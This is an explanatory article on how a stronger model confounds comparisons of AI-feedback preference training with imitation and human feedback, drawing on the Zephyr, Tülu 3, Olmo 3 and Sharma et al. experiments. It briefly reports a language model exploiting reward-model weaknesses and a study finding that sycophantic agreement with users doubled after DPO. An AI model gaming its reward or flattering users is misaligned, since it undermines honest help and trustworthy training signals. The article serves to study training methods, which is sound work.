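# Stronger-teacher confounds in comparisons of AI and human feedback

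## How a stronger model enters preference training

In preference training, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. The judges were originally people, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, Anthropic used a language model as the judge and called the result reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, or LAIF in some papers). AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more and one AI label costs less than a cent.

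Models often score much higher after AI-feedback training than before it. The AI judge is usually a strong model, often much stronger than the one that wrote the trained model's earlier training text. The training method and the strength of the model behind the data therefore change together, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The stronger-teacher confound means crediting the method with a gain that comes from the stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues traced virtually all of the gain in a popular recipe to this confound.

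### The two stages and their loss functions

A freshly pretrained model continues text, and it may meet a question with more questions. Developers deal with this first, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts $x$ with responses $y$, which people or another model have written, and train the model to reproduce the responses word by word. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

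where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on exactly those words. Nothing in it depends on whether $y$ is any good, so a model that fits mediocre answers perfectly will give mediocre answers.

Preference training comes next. Its data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To turn labels into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which gives every response a hidden score, or reward, $r$:

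$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, and a difference of 2 means the higher-reward response is preferred about 88% of the time. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

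In the older form of the method, developers fit a separate reward model to the labels by choosing the $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable. They then use reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term pushes the model towards responses with high reward. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is included because the learned reward is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the model may drift far from the reference and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

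Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the model itself. Let $s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measure how much likelier the model is than the reference to write $y$. The loss is then

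$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

averaged over the labelled pairs.

The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

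The exact solution is the SFT model reweighted by reward, so a response that the SFT model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with $\beta$. Weak SFT data therefore limit what later preference training can achieve.

### Who does what

Papers in this field use overlapping names for the participants, and the confound hides easily behind them. Five roles are enough to keep things straight. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" A *teacher*, say GPT-3.5, writes an answer, and the *student*, the model in training, learns to reproduce it during SFT. For the preference stage two *response sources* each write an answer. One blames dryness; the other explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. A *critic*, say GPT-4, marks the answer about starch as better, and DPO adjusts the student accordingly. Finally an *evaluator*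 compares the finished student's answer with a fixed reference answer. The share of prompts on which the student's answer comes out ahead is its win rate. (A proper test uses prompts that the student never saw in training, so the bread question would really have to drop out before this last step.)

One model can fill several roles in preference training. In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the student writes both answers in each pair after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and people judge them. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an influential small open chat model, divides these roles among more models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the SFT dialogues. Four other models answered each preference prompt, and GPT-4 scored their answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became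 the rejected one. GPT-4 was also the evaluator on the two main chat tests.

Tunstall and colleagues use "teacher" for both the model that writes and the model that judges, and they call both stages distillation, the passing of a stronger model's abilities to a student. That description of their project is candid and accurate, but using one word for both jobs makes it easy to miss that GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT data and GPT-4 did the judging. Sharma and colleagues distinguish teacher, critic and evaluator, which makes the mismatch between the two models easier to see. The response source should have a name too, since the compared answers may come from models that appear nowhere else in the pipeline.

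### The confound in a small example

Imagine a laboratory with a student, a weak model and a strong model. The win rates below are invented.

| Run | SFT responses from | Preference labels from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak model | none | 50% |
| B | weak model | strong model | 62% |
| C | strong model | none | not run |

The laboratory publishes A and B and reports that preference training adds 12 points. Every number in the report is right. Yet the strong model contributed to B and had no part in A, and the obvious rival use of it, having it write the SFT responses, is missing. Write $W_A$, $W_B$ and $W_C$ for the three win rates. The published gain then splits as

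$$W_B - W_A = (W_B - W_C) + (W_C - W_A)$$

The difference $W_C - W_A$ is the benefit of a better teacher without preference training, and $W_B - W_C$ is what preference training adds over imitating the same strong model. If C would have scored 61%, preference training accounts for one of the twelve points. At 53%, it would account for nine, and the laboratory's explanation would mostly hold. At 66%, preference training would have been a worse use of the strong model than imitating it.

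The student in run B is still better than the student in run A, and someone who only wants a good chatbot may not care why. But if run C scored 61%, the laboratory could have had nearly the same improvement without preference training, and "preference training works" would overstate its finding. The labels would still have carried some information, since they raised a weakly taught student's score by 12 points in run B.

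### Labels and text

A strong model can influence the student through its judgements or through its own writing, and the two differ greatly in how much information they can pass on. Lambert counts both as distillation in the loose modern sense, in which a stronger model supplies labels, completions, critiques or other supervision.

A label on a pair is a binary choice, so it holds at most one bit. The preference data behind Zephyr cover about 64,000 prompts, so at one pair per prompt, GPT-4's choices hold at most eight kilobytes. The preferred answers, if they average even two hundred words, take up tens of megabytes, although the student could have predicted a good part of that by itself. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training tools, draws the same contrast for reinforcement learning. A grade on the student's own output teaches a fixed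 number of bits however long the output is, while a teacher's text gives a signal at every token (a word or piece of a word). The post compares learning from the grade to playing chess uncoached and finding out only who won, and learning from the text to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

When the student writes both responses, the strong critic can influence training only through its labels. It can separate the student's better habits from its worse ones, but it cannot show the student a new answer. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive a strict version of this limit, in which DPO does not raise the probability of a good response that is never among those compared. This is too strict for a real network, where training on one answer also changes the probability of others, but the limit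 still broadly applies.

A stronger model's text enters preference training when that model writes some of the responses being compared. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset of human preferences. Asked who the South African president is, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. A person judged the pair and preferred GPT-4's answer. Training a student on this pair with DPO pushes it towards GPT-4's sentences, including both the correct name and the cautious manner. Training on human feedback can therefore also distil a stronger model, if that model wrote the preferred responses.

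How close does this come to plain imitation? In one setting, very close. Pan and colleagues analyse DPO with preferred responses that people or a strong model wrote in advance and rejected responses that the student produces afresh as it trains. For small $\beta$ they obtain

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

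which is SFT on the preferred text plus a mild pull back towards the starting model. The reason is simple. When $\beta$ is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, and the push away from the rejected responses averages out to zero because they are samples from the student's own distribution: $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = 0$. Only the pull towards the preferred text survives.

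Their experimental results are consistent with the algebra. They further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT, once with this form of DPO and once with more SFT, using the same high-quality responses. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an AI evaluator and a correction for length. DPO raised the score to 37.6. Further SFT, which uses no rejected responses, raised it to 35.8, a gain of about 23 points compared with DPO's 25.

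The equivalence is looser in most published recipes, which use pairs that stay fixed throughout training, but the quality of the preferred response still seems to matter most. When Pan and colleagues kept the best responses on the preferred side and varied the quality of the rejected ones, scores ranged from 33.6 to 36.5. When they kept the worst responses on the rejected side, better preferred responses raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. One limitation is that they measured response quality with a single reward model.

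A rival view, delta learning, holds that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. According to Lambert, the developers of two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, followed this approach, taking preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a sibling with 0.6 billion. Delta learning may well be right about what drives the learning, but this makes little difference to the confound, because the student still trains towards text from a much larger model. To attribute an improvement to the contrast, researchers need to compare against a run that only imitates the preferred responses.

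### Two comparisons that are easy to mix up

A strong model can write answers for the student to copy, or it can judge pairs of answers. Comparing these two uses tests AI feedback against imitation, and run C in the table is the missing control for that comparison. The comparison between AI and human feedback is about whether a model or a person should do the judging. Both of its arms involve preference training, and a clean version changes only the judge, keeping the student, the SFT data and the response pairs the same.

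Sharma and colleagues warn that a finding that imitation matches AI feedback does not carry over to human feedback. They explain that writing a detailed, well-informed answer to every prompt is hard, and annotators may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it at scale. Picking the better of two answers is much easier. People can therefore recognise answers better than any they would have written, and their preferences can take a student model past the human-written text it started from. A strong language model writes good answers easily, so training the student to copy them is a serious alternative to using the stronger model's preferences.

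A stronger model can still confound a comparison of AI and human critics through the answers being judged. If the AI arm uses answers from several strong models and the human arm uses answers from the student, the AI arm has better text as well as a different judge, so a win for it is only weak evidence about the judge. If both arms use identical pairs, the strong model affects only the labels. Its skill and faults as a judge are then part of what the experiment is meant to measure. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but high in bias.

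## Evidence from published open-model recipes

Several teams have released open models with their training data and the test scores from each training stage. These recipes are only observational evidence, because the developers were trying to build a good model and mostly did not vary the student, data, critic or settings one at a time. The public data are still very useful because anyone can look up which model wrote which answers.

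### Who wrote Zephyr's data

Later teams reused much of the recipe for Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues first trained its student, Mistral 7B, on UltraChat, a dataset described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023). UltraChat contains about 1.5 million dialogues between two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of them playing the user. Tunstall and colleagues cut these to about 200,000 after a student trained on the full set picked up some of its teacher's verbal habits, such as answering a question about how to clean a car by first saying "I don't have personal experiences".

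The preference stage used UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), which has 64,000 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 scored their answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own responses. The others ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged GPT-4's scores for each model. GPT-4's own responses had the highest average, 4.50, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's at 4.48. The next highest were WizardLM-70B at 4.14 and Bard at 4.12, and Falcon-40B was last at 2.57.

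GPT-4 judged the answers to every prompt in the preference stage. If every model had the same chance of being drawn, GPT-4 also wrote answers to about 24% of the prompts, or some 15,000, while neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 answered about 57% of them. Much of the preferred text came from models that GPT-4 rated below the student's original teacher.

### The comparison with Llama2-Chat-70B

Zephyr drew attention because it has 7 billion parameters but seemed to match Llama2-Chat-70B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama2-Chat-70B scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Llama2-Chat-70B had a win rate of 92.66% and Zephyr had 90.60%, a gap of about one and a half standard errors.

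The comparison between Zephyr and Meta's model is close to worthless as a test of AI feedback against human feedback. The base models differ, and one is ten times the size of the other. The SFT data and the prompts and answers in the preference data also differ. Meta used reinforcement learning, while Tunstall and colleagues used DPO and did not make safety a goal. GPT-4 also evaluated Zephyr after providing feedback used to train it. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it.

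Tunstall and colleagues list Vicuna-33B and WizardLM-70B as trained with SFT on a stronger model's text, with no preference training. Vicuna scored 7.12 on MT-Bench and WizardLM scored 7.71. Both beat Llama2-Chat-70B, which was trained on human feedback, and WizardLM also beat Zephyr. A model evidently didn't need AI preference labels to outscore Llama2-Chat-70B on this test.

Ivison and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting every run from the same student, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after SFT. They trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, and to 58.1 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the best dataset with human labels. The base model and SFT data can't explain this 2.9-point difference. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the source of their answers, so the choice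 of an AI or human judge may explain all of the difference or none of it.

### Zephyr's ablation

Tunstall and colleagues also asked whether preference training was necessary. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
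| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% |

The model trained with DPO but without SFT performed very poorly, partly because it never learned the chat format and kept printing its markers. When DPO followed SFT, it added 0.36 on MT-Bench and 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both tests, but each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the AlpacaEval gain is indistinguishable from noise. The released model, after three passes of DPO, improved clearly on both tests.

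The most important arm here is the one that continued SFT, in which Tunstall and colleagues trained the student to copy the answers GPT-4 had ranked first. Its scores fell by 0.45 on MT-Bench and about 7 points on AlpacaEval. Scores did not fall with DPO, which used the same preferred answers paired with worse ones. This is evidence for preference training, because copying the preferred answers apparently can't explain DPO's results.

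Zephyr's ablation only partly tests the stronger-teacher confound. The missing run C in the invented laboratory example would have the student imitate the strong model, here GPT-4. In the ablation, the teacher was whichever of four randomly drawn models won. On more than half of the prompts, the winner was a model with a lower average score than GPT-3.5, which had already taught the student. The extra SFT may therefore have replaced a good teacher with a slightly worse one. The drop in quality may be small, because the best of four answers can be much better than the average answer from the model that wrote it. The student also had to imitate 17 different models, which is a poor way to learn a consistent style.

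The ablation counts against the idea that Zephyr's gain from DPO came just from imitating the preferred answers. It does not rule out that SFT on only GPT-4's answers might have done as well as DPO, or better.

Ivison and colleagues tested whether the strength of the models that write the responses matters. They split UltraFeedback's models into strong, middle and weak groups and built 10,000 preference pairs from each, keeping GPT-4's scores as the labels. After DPO, their student averaged 57.3 with the strong group's answers, 58.1 with the middle group's and 57.5 with the weak group's. They conclude that GPT-4's choices matter more than the quality of the models behind the answers. This is good evidence against the idea that a student gains from preference data only by copying strong text. However, all three runs gained so little over the starting score of 56.8 that noise could easily mask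 a modest effect of the text. GPT-4 was also the critic in all three, so the comparison doesn't remove its influence through the labels.

### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released *Tülu 3* about a year after Zephyr. Its student models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, have 8, 70 and, in a later release, 405 billion parameters. The preference pipeline is an enlarged version of UltraFeedback. Four models answer each prompt, GPT-4o scores the answers on the same four qualities, and the developers form pairs from the scores much as Zephyr's did.

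The pool included GPT-4o itself and 21 open models, ranging in size from InternLM2.5 1.8B to Qwen2.5 72B. For some prompts, the student's own SFT version wrote one of the answers, which improved the results. The final mixes had about 271,000 pairs for the 8B student and 334,000 for the 70B student.

In the SFT stage, Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers if a person or a frontier model had written them. If a prompt had no answer, or one from a weaker model, they generally had GPT-4o write a new one. Unlike the critic in Zephyr's recipe, GPT-4o had therefore already served as a teacher before it acted as the critic in the second stage, so preference training added less that was new.

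DPO still helped, raising the 8B student's average over the test suite from 60.6 to 64.7 and the 70B student's from 72.6 to 76.2. But the gains varied widely across tests. The 8B student's score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored by an AI evaluator, and from 31.5 to 42.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers. Its coding scores fell, and its safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2. Anyone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would greatly overestimate how much preference training improved the model overall.

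This recipe isn't free of the confound, even though GPT-4o was on both sides of the comparison. The SFT data were a blend of about 939,000 prompts, and many of the answers came from older collections of language tasks or from human volunteers. The chat score also depends heavily on which parts of the blend are included. When Lambert and colleagues left out WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-4, the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 12.4 to 7.5. A model trained only on GPT-4o's answers might have started much closer to 33.5.

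One of their experiments isolates the critic by keeping 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and their answers fixed and changing only the model that judged them. Students trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, and those trained on labels from Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest critic by this measure, averaged 56.6. The other three critics fell in between. Once the critic is reasonably competent, a better one seems to improve the student very little. All five critics were strong models, and none of the labels came from people, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of human feedback.

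Another result suggests that the text of the answers matters. Replacing UltraFeedback with the new preference mix improved the 70B student's score by 3.3 points and the 8B student's by 1.8. Lambert and colleagues suspect that most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B student, which would leave it little to learn from them. That explanation fits the stronger-teacher confound but is hard to reconcile with the flat results from Ivison and colleagues. However, the new mix was also several times larger and had different prompts, so the experiment by Ivison and colleagues is better controlled.

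Zephyr's developers tested continued SFT on the preferred answers alone, but none of these Tülu 3 experiments does. There is therefore no control for how much of Tülu 3's DPO gain comes from imitating those answers.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3, the successor to these models from the same institute, changed the preference stage more. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides that stage into three parts. One consists of 125,000 delta-learning pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without using a critic to compare them. Another has 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model.

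If the confound explained everything, imitating Qwen3-32B's answers should work about as well as DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on those answers made the model worse, while DPO that used them as the preferred answers, paired with the small model's answers, made it better.

This is a stronger control than Zephyr's, because a single capable model wrote all the text that the student imitated. The most likely explanation is that Olmo 3's SFT data were already about as good as anything Qwen3-32B could add, so the preference stage did not introduce a better teacher. Extra SFT can also do harm for other reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate. The finding is consistent with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), whose experiments matched the performance of Tülu 3's preference data using pairs from much weaker models.

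The source of the pairs affects sycophancy as well as average scores. The 2026 study of sycophancy found that Olmo 3's 7B model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, a difference that a single score for the whole stage would not show.

Other teams have kept the older design and enlarged it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 response models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. Researchers also reuse released data. *WildTrace* (2026) studies how to detect a model's training data, using Olmo 3 models trained afresh on the published SFT and preference sets. Researchers who reuse a preference set inherit its mixture of responses from strong and weak models, whether or not that mixture is relevant to their question.

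Olmo 3 directly tests imitation of the preferred answers, and Tülu 3 varies the critic while holding the text fixed. Neither experiment includes human labels on the same pairs, which a comparison with human feedback would need.

### Reading a before-and-after score

The size of a recipe's gain can also change with the training settings, even when the critic and the answers stay the same. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, rescored Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model scored 7.57 and the released DPO model 13.42. They then repeated DPO from the same SFT model on the same data, choosing checkpoints by validation loss. This scored 14.03 with $\beta$ at Zephyr's original value of 0.1, and 16.25 with $\beta$ at 0.01. The gain over SFT with the lower $\beta$ was almost 50% larger than the released model's gain.

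The gain from UltraFeedback depends even more on the student model. Liu and his co-authors ran the same training on a 7B version of Tülu 2, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 its score rose only from 8.50 to 9.38. The same preference data had added about six and a half points to Zephyr's SFT model. The two students differ in both base model and SFT data, so it's hard to say which was responsible for the difference in gains.

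The SFT baseline also varies between training runs. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70B SFT model with three random seeds and got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. They kept the best one, which suited their purposes and makes their reported DPO gain of 3.6 points look more credible. A team that trained only once and got 70.0 might have reported a considerably larger gain. In an earlier round of tuning, they took one SFT model that scored 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with various algorithms and settings. The resulting scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3.

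Scores from before and after a preference stage can establish that it improved a particular student on a particular test. In the notation of the laboratory example, they give $W_B - W_A$ but do not measure $W_C$, the score from imitating the stronger model directly. The recipes also don't settle whether $W_C$ is usually above or below $W_A$. Further imitation lowered the scores of both Zephyr and Olmo 3, but Zephyr's student never had GPT-4 as its sole teacher. Finding out requires a run in which GPT-4 is the student's only teacher.

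## A controlled experiment with one strong model as both teacher and critic

Sharma and colleagues included such a run in a larger experiment that used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude as teachers. They posted a preprint in February 2024, four months after Zephyr's release, and published the final version at NeurIPS later that year. They called AI-feedback training RLAIF in the preprint and LAIF in the conference version. The second name fits better because nearly all of the training used DPO and involved no reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

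People wrote the prompts, but nobody wrote or judged answers for the experiment. It compares AI feedback with imitation and has no human-feedback arm.

### Four ways to use the same prompts

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. Sharma and colleagues kept the about 46,000 conversations that had a single question and answer. GPT-3.5 had written the original answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same questions, so each prompt had three answers. The students were pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

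The main runs below used GPT-4 as the strong model. Runs A, B and C match those of the invented laboratory, and run D is new.

| Run | SFT answers | Answers in each preference pair | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-3.5, all prompts | none | none |
| B | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-3.5 and the student | GPT-4 |
| C | GPT-4, all prompts | none | none |
| D | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 and the student | GPT-4 |

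In B and D, the student first went through SFT on 10% of the prompts. It then answered the remaining 90%, and the critic chose between the student's answer and the teacher's. DPO trained the student on those choices.

Comparing DPO on every prompt with SFT on every prompt would be cleaner, but preference training works badly on a model that has had no SFT, as Zephyr's ablation also found, so the feedback runs needed some SFT. Sharma and colleagues chose to use 10% of the SFT data after training Llama 7B on increasing amounts of it. The model's score rose quickly at first and then hardly moved, so a feedback run should lose little by giving up the other 90%. They checked this on only one small student, and a stronger one might have gained more from the extra data.

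Most pipelines draw both answers in a pair from the student. Sharma and colleagues found that including one of the teacher's answers produced better models, so they used this method to make AI feedback perform as well as possible.

The test was AlpacaEval, whose 805 prompts do not overlap with the training set. The instructions for the project's code, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms as *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Language Models*, confirm that this was the original AlpacaEval, not AlpacaEval 2. The win rates are therefore not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 scores for Zephyr and Tülu 3.

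The evaluator was always the same model as the critic and used the same written instructions in both roles. The student therefore trained on the kind of judgement that would later decide its score in the feedback runs, but not in the SFT runs. This should favour feedback, although GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favour the SFT student that imitates it.

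### What happened to the win rates

AI feedback looked very good against the usual baseline. Run B beat run A by a wide margin for almost every student, often by more than 10 percentage points. Claude's feedback had a similar effect. The one exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback.

Run C then matched or beat run B for every student, so simply copying GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as copying some of GPT-3.5's answers and then training on GPT-4's preferences. The same was true of copying Claude's answers when Claude was the critic and evaluator.

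Sharma and colleagues show most of the win rates in charts, but the numbers they print allow a rough reconstruction for Mistral 7B. After GPT-4's feedback it scored 71.1%. Elsewhere they give its gain from DPO as 14.43 points, which implies that it scored about 56.7% after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. They put the gain from SFT on GPT-4's answers at roughly 20 points, for a score of about 77%. In the notation of the laboratory example,

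$$\underbrace{14.4}_{W_B-W_A}\;\approx\;\underbrace{-5.6}_{W_B-W_C}\;+\;\underbrace{20}_{W_C-W_A}$$

The starting point here is SFT on a tenth of the prompts instead of all of them, so it only approximates run A. The sign of the middle term is still fairly clear, since preference training was a worse use of GPT-4 than imitation for this student.

In run D, GPT-4 was both teacher and critic. SFT on a tenth of its answers gave the students a much better start than GPT-3.5's answers had. GPT-4's feedback then added little or nothing, and the finished students did about as well as those in run C or somewhat worse. Sharma and colleagues report the same test with Claude in both roles only for Llama 7B. Claude's feedback didn't improve that student, which scored lower than one trained by SFT on all of Claude's answers. Because Llama 7B had also gained the least from GPT-4's feedback, the Claude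 run adds only modest support for the GPT-4 result.

### Where the gain in run B came from

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement from feedback "virtually entirely" to using a weaker teacher than critic. Every answer in run B came from GPT-3.5 or the student, so the student was not copying GPT-4. GPT-4 influenced the student only by choosing between answers to about 41,000 prompts, which amounts to about five kilobytes of information at one bit per choice.

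Those five kilobytes of labels apparently raised Mistral 7B's win rate by 14 points. The student learned something from them that it had not learned from GPT-3.5's answers alone. The gain also depended on the teacher being weak, which left room for the labels to help. When the teacher was as good as the critic, most of that room disappeared.

A result from Pan and colleagues suggests how a student can benefit this much without seeing any better text. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the DPO loss is lowest when

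$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, and the student learns to write like the winners. Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which raises the ratio to the 20th power. An answer 10% more common among winners than among losers would then become nearly seven times as likely, relative to an answer equally common in both. DPO can therefore exaggerate whatever separates winners from losers, such as more detail or a clearer layout. The formula shows only the direction of the effect, because real training stops well short of this optimum and the answers in each pair weren't independent of the critic's choice.

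Exaggeration can't supply facts or arguments that appear in neither answer. The student in run C got those too, because it was trained on GPT-4's own answers to all 46,000 prompts. Runs B and C use the same prompts and the same strong model but pass on very different amounts of that model's knowledge. The comparison is fair for a developer who has access to GPT-4 and wants to know what to ask it for. It is a less clean test of the two training objectives, because the runs also differ in their training text.

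Run D comes closer to holding the text fixed, since GPT-4's answers appear in both stages. But GPT-4 was choosing between its own answer and one from a much smaller model, and it probably picked its own most of the time. If it did so in 95% of pairs, each label would carry less than 0.3 bits of information. DPO would mostly have pushed the student towards GPT-4's text, as SFT does, which would help explain why D and C ended up close together.

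The harder test for imitation would start with a student that GPT-4 had taught well, draw both answers from that student, and let GPT-4 choose between them. The student could learn from these labels which of its own habits to keep. Sharma and colleagues preferred to include teacher answers in the pairs, which suggests that this approach would have worked less well in their setting, but they don't report a separate comparison between it and run C.

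The reported runs also don't include the mixed cases, in which Claude teaches and GPT-4 judges or the other way round. These would help explain why the gain disappeared in run D. A critic's feedback may help little unless the critic is stronger than the teacher. Or it may help little when the critic has exactly the same preferences as the teacher, in which case an equally strong critic from another company might still help.

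### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, perhaps because its own answers were too poor to make useful pairs, or because it could not learn much from any pairs. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on the pairs made for Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on the pairs made for Llama 7B. The win rates below each have a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

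| Pairs made for | Llama 7B's win rate | Mistral 7B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs changed each student's result by 2.6 points, about as much as chance could produce. The gap between the students was 23.5 points with either set of pairs. Mistral 7B learned nearly as well from Llama's pairs as from its own, and Llama did little better with Mistral's pairs than with its own.

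Sharma and colleagues think this suggests that the result of preference training depends heavily on the pretrained model. They suggest that some models may lack the internal representations that feedback could build on, which might also explain why no student improved much beyond SFT on GPT-4's answers. This explanation is speculative, because the swap showed that Llama's answers were not the main obstacle but did not directly test the models' representations.

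The swap also changed only half of the answers, the ones written by the students. GPT-3.5 wrote the other half in both sets of pairs. The students' answers probably lost more often than they won, since they came from smaller models imitating GPT-3.5. If so, the swap mainly changed the rejected answers, which Pan and colleagues found matter much less than the preferred ones. Replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's might have changed the scores much more.

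*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) offers a later explanation of why DPO fails to help some students. The paper compares two ways of training several small models on a stronger teacher's correct solutions to maths problems: SFT on those solutions, and DPO with them as the preferred answers and incorrect ones as the rejected answers. DPO matched or beat SFT for most of the students, but it left Gemma-2-2B close to where it had started and fell behind SFT for another small model with one of the two teachers. These students had given the teacher's solutions the lowest probability before training. DPO worked for them too when a round of SFT came first.

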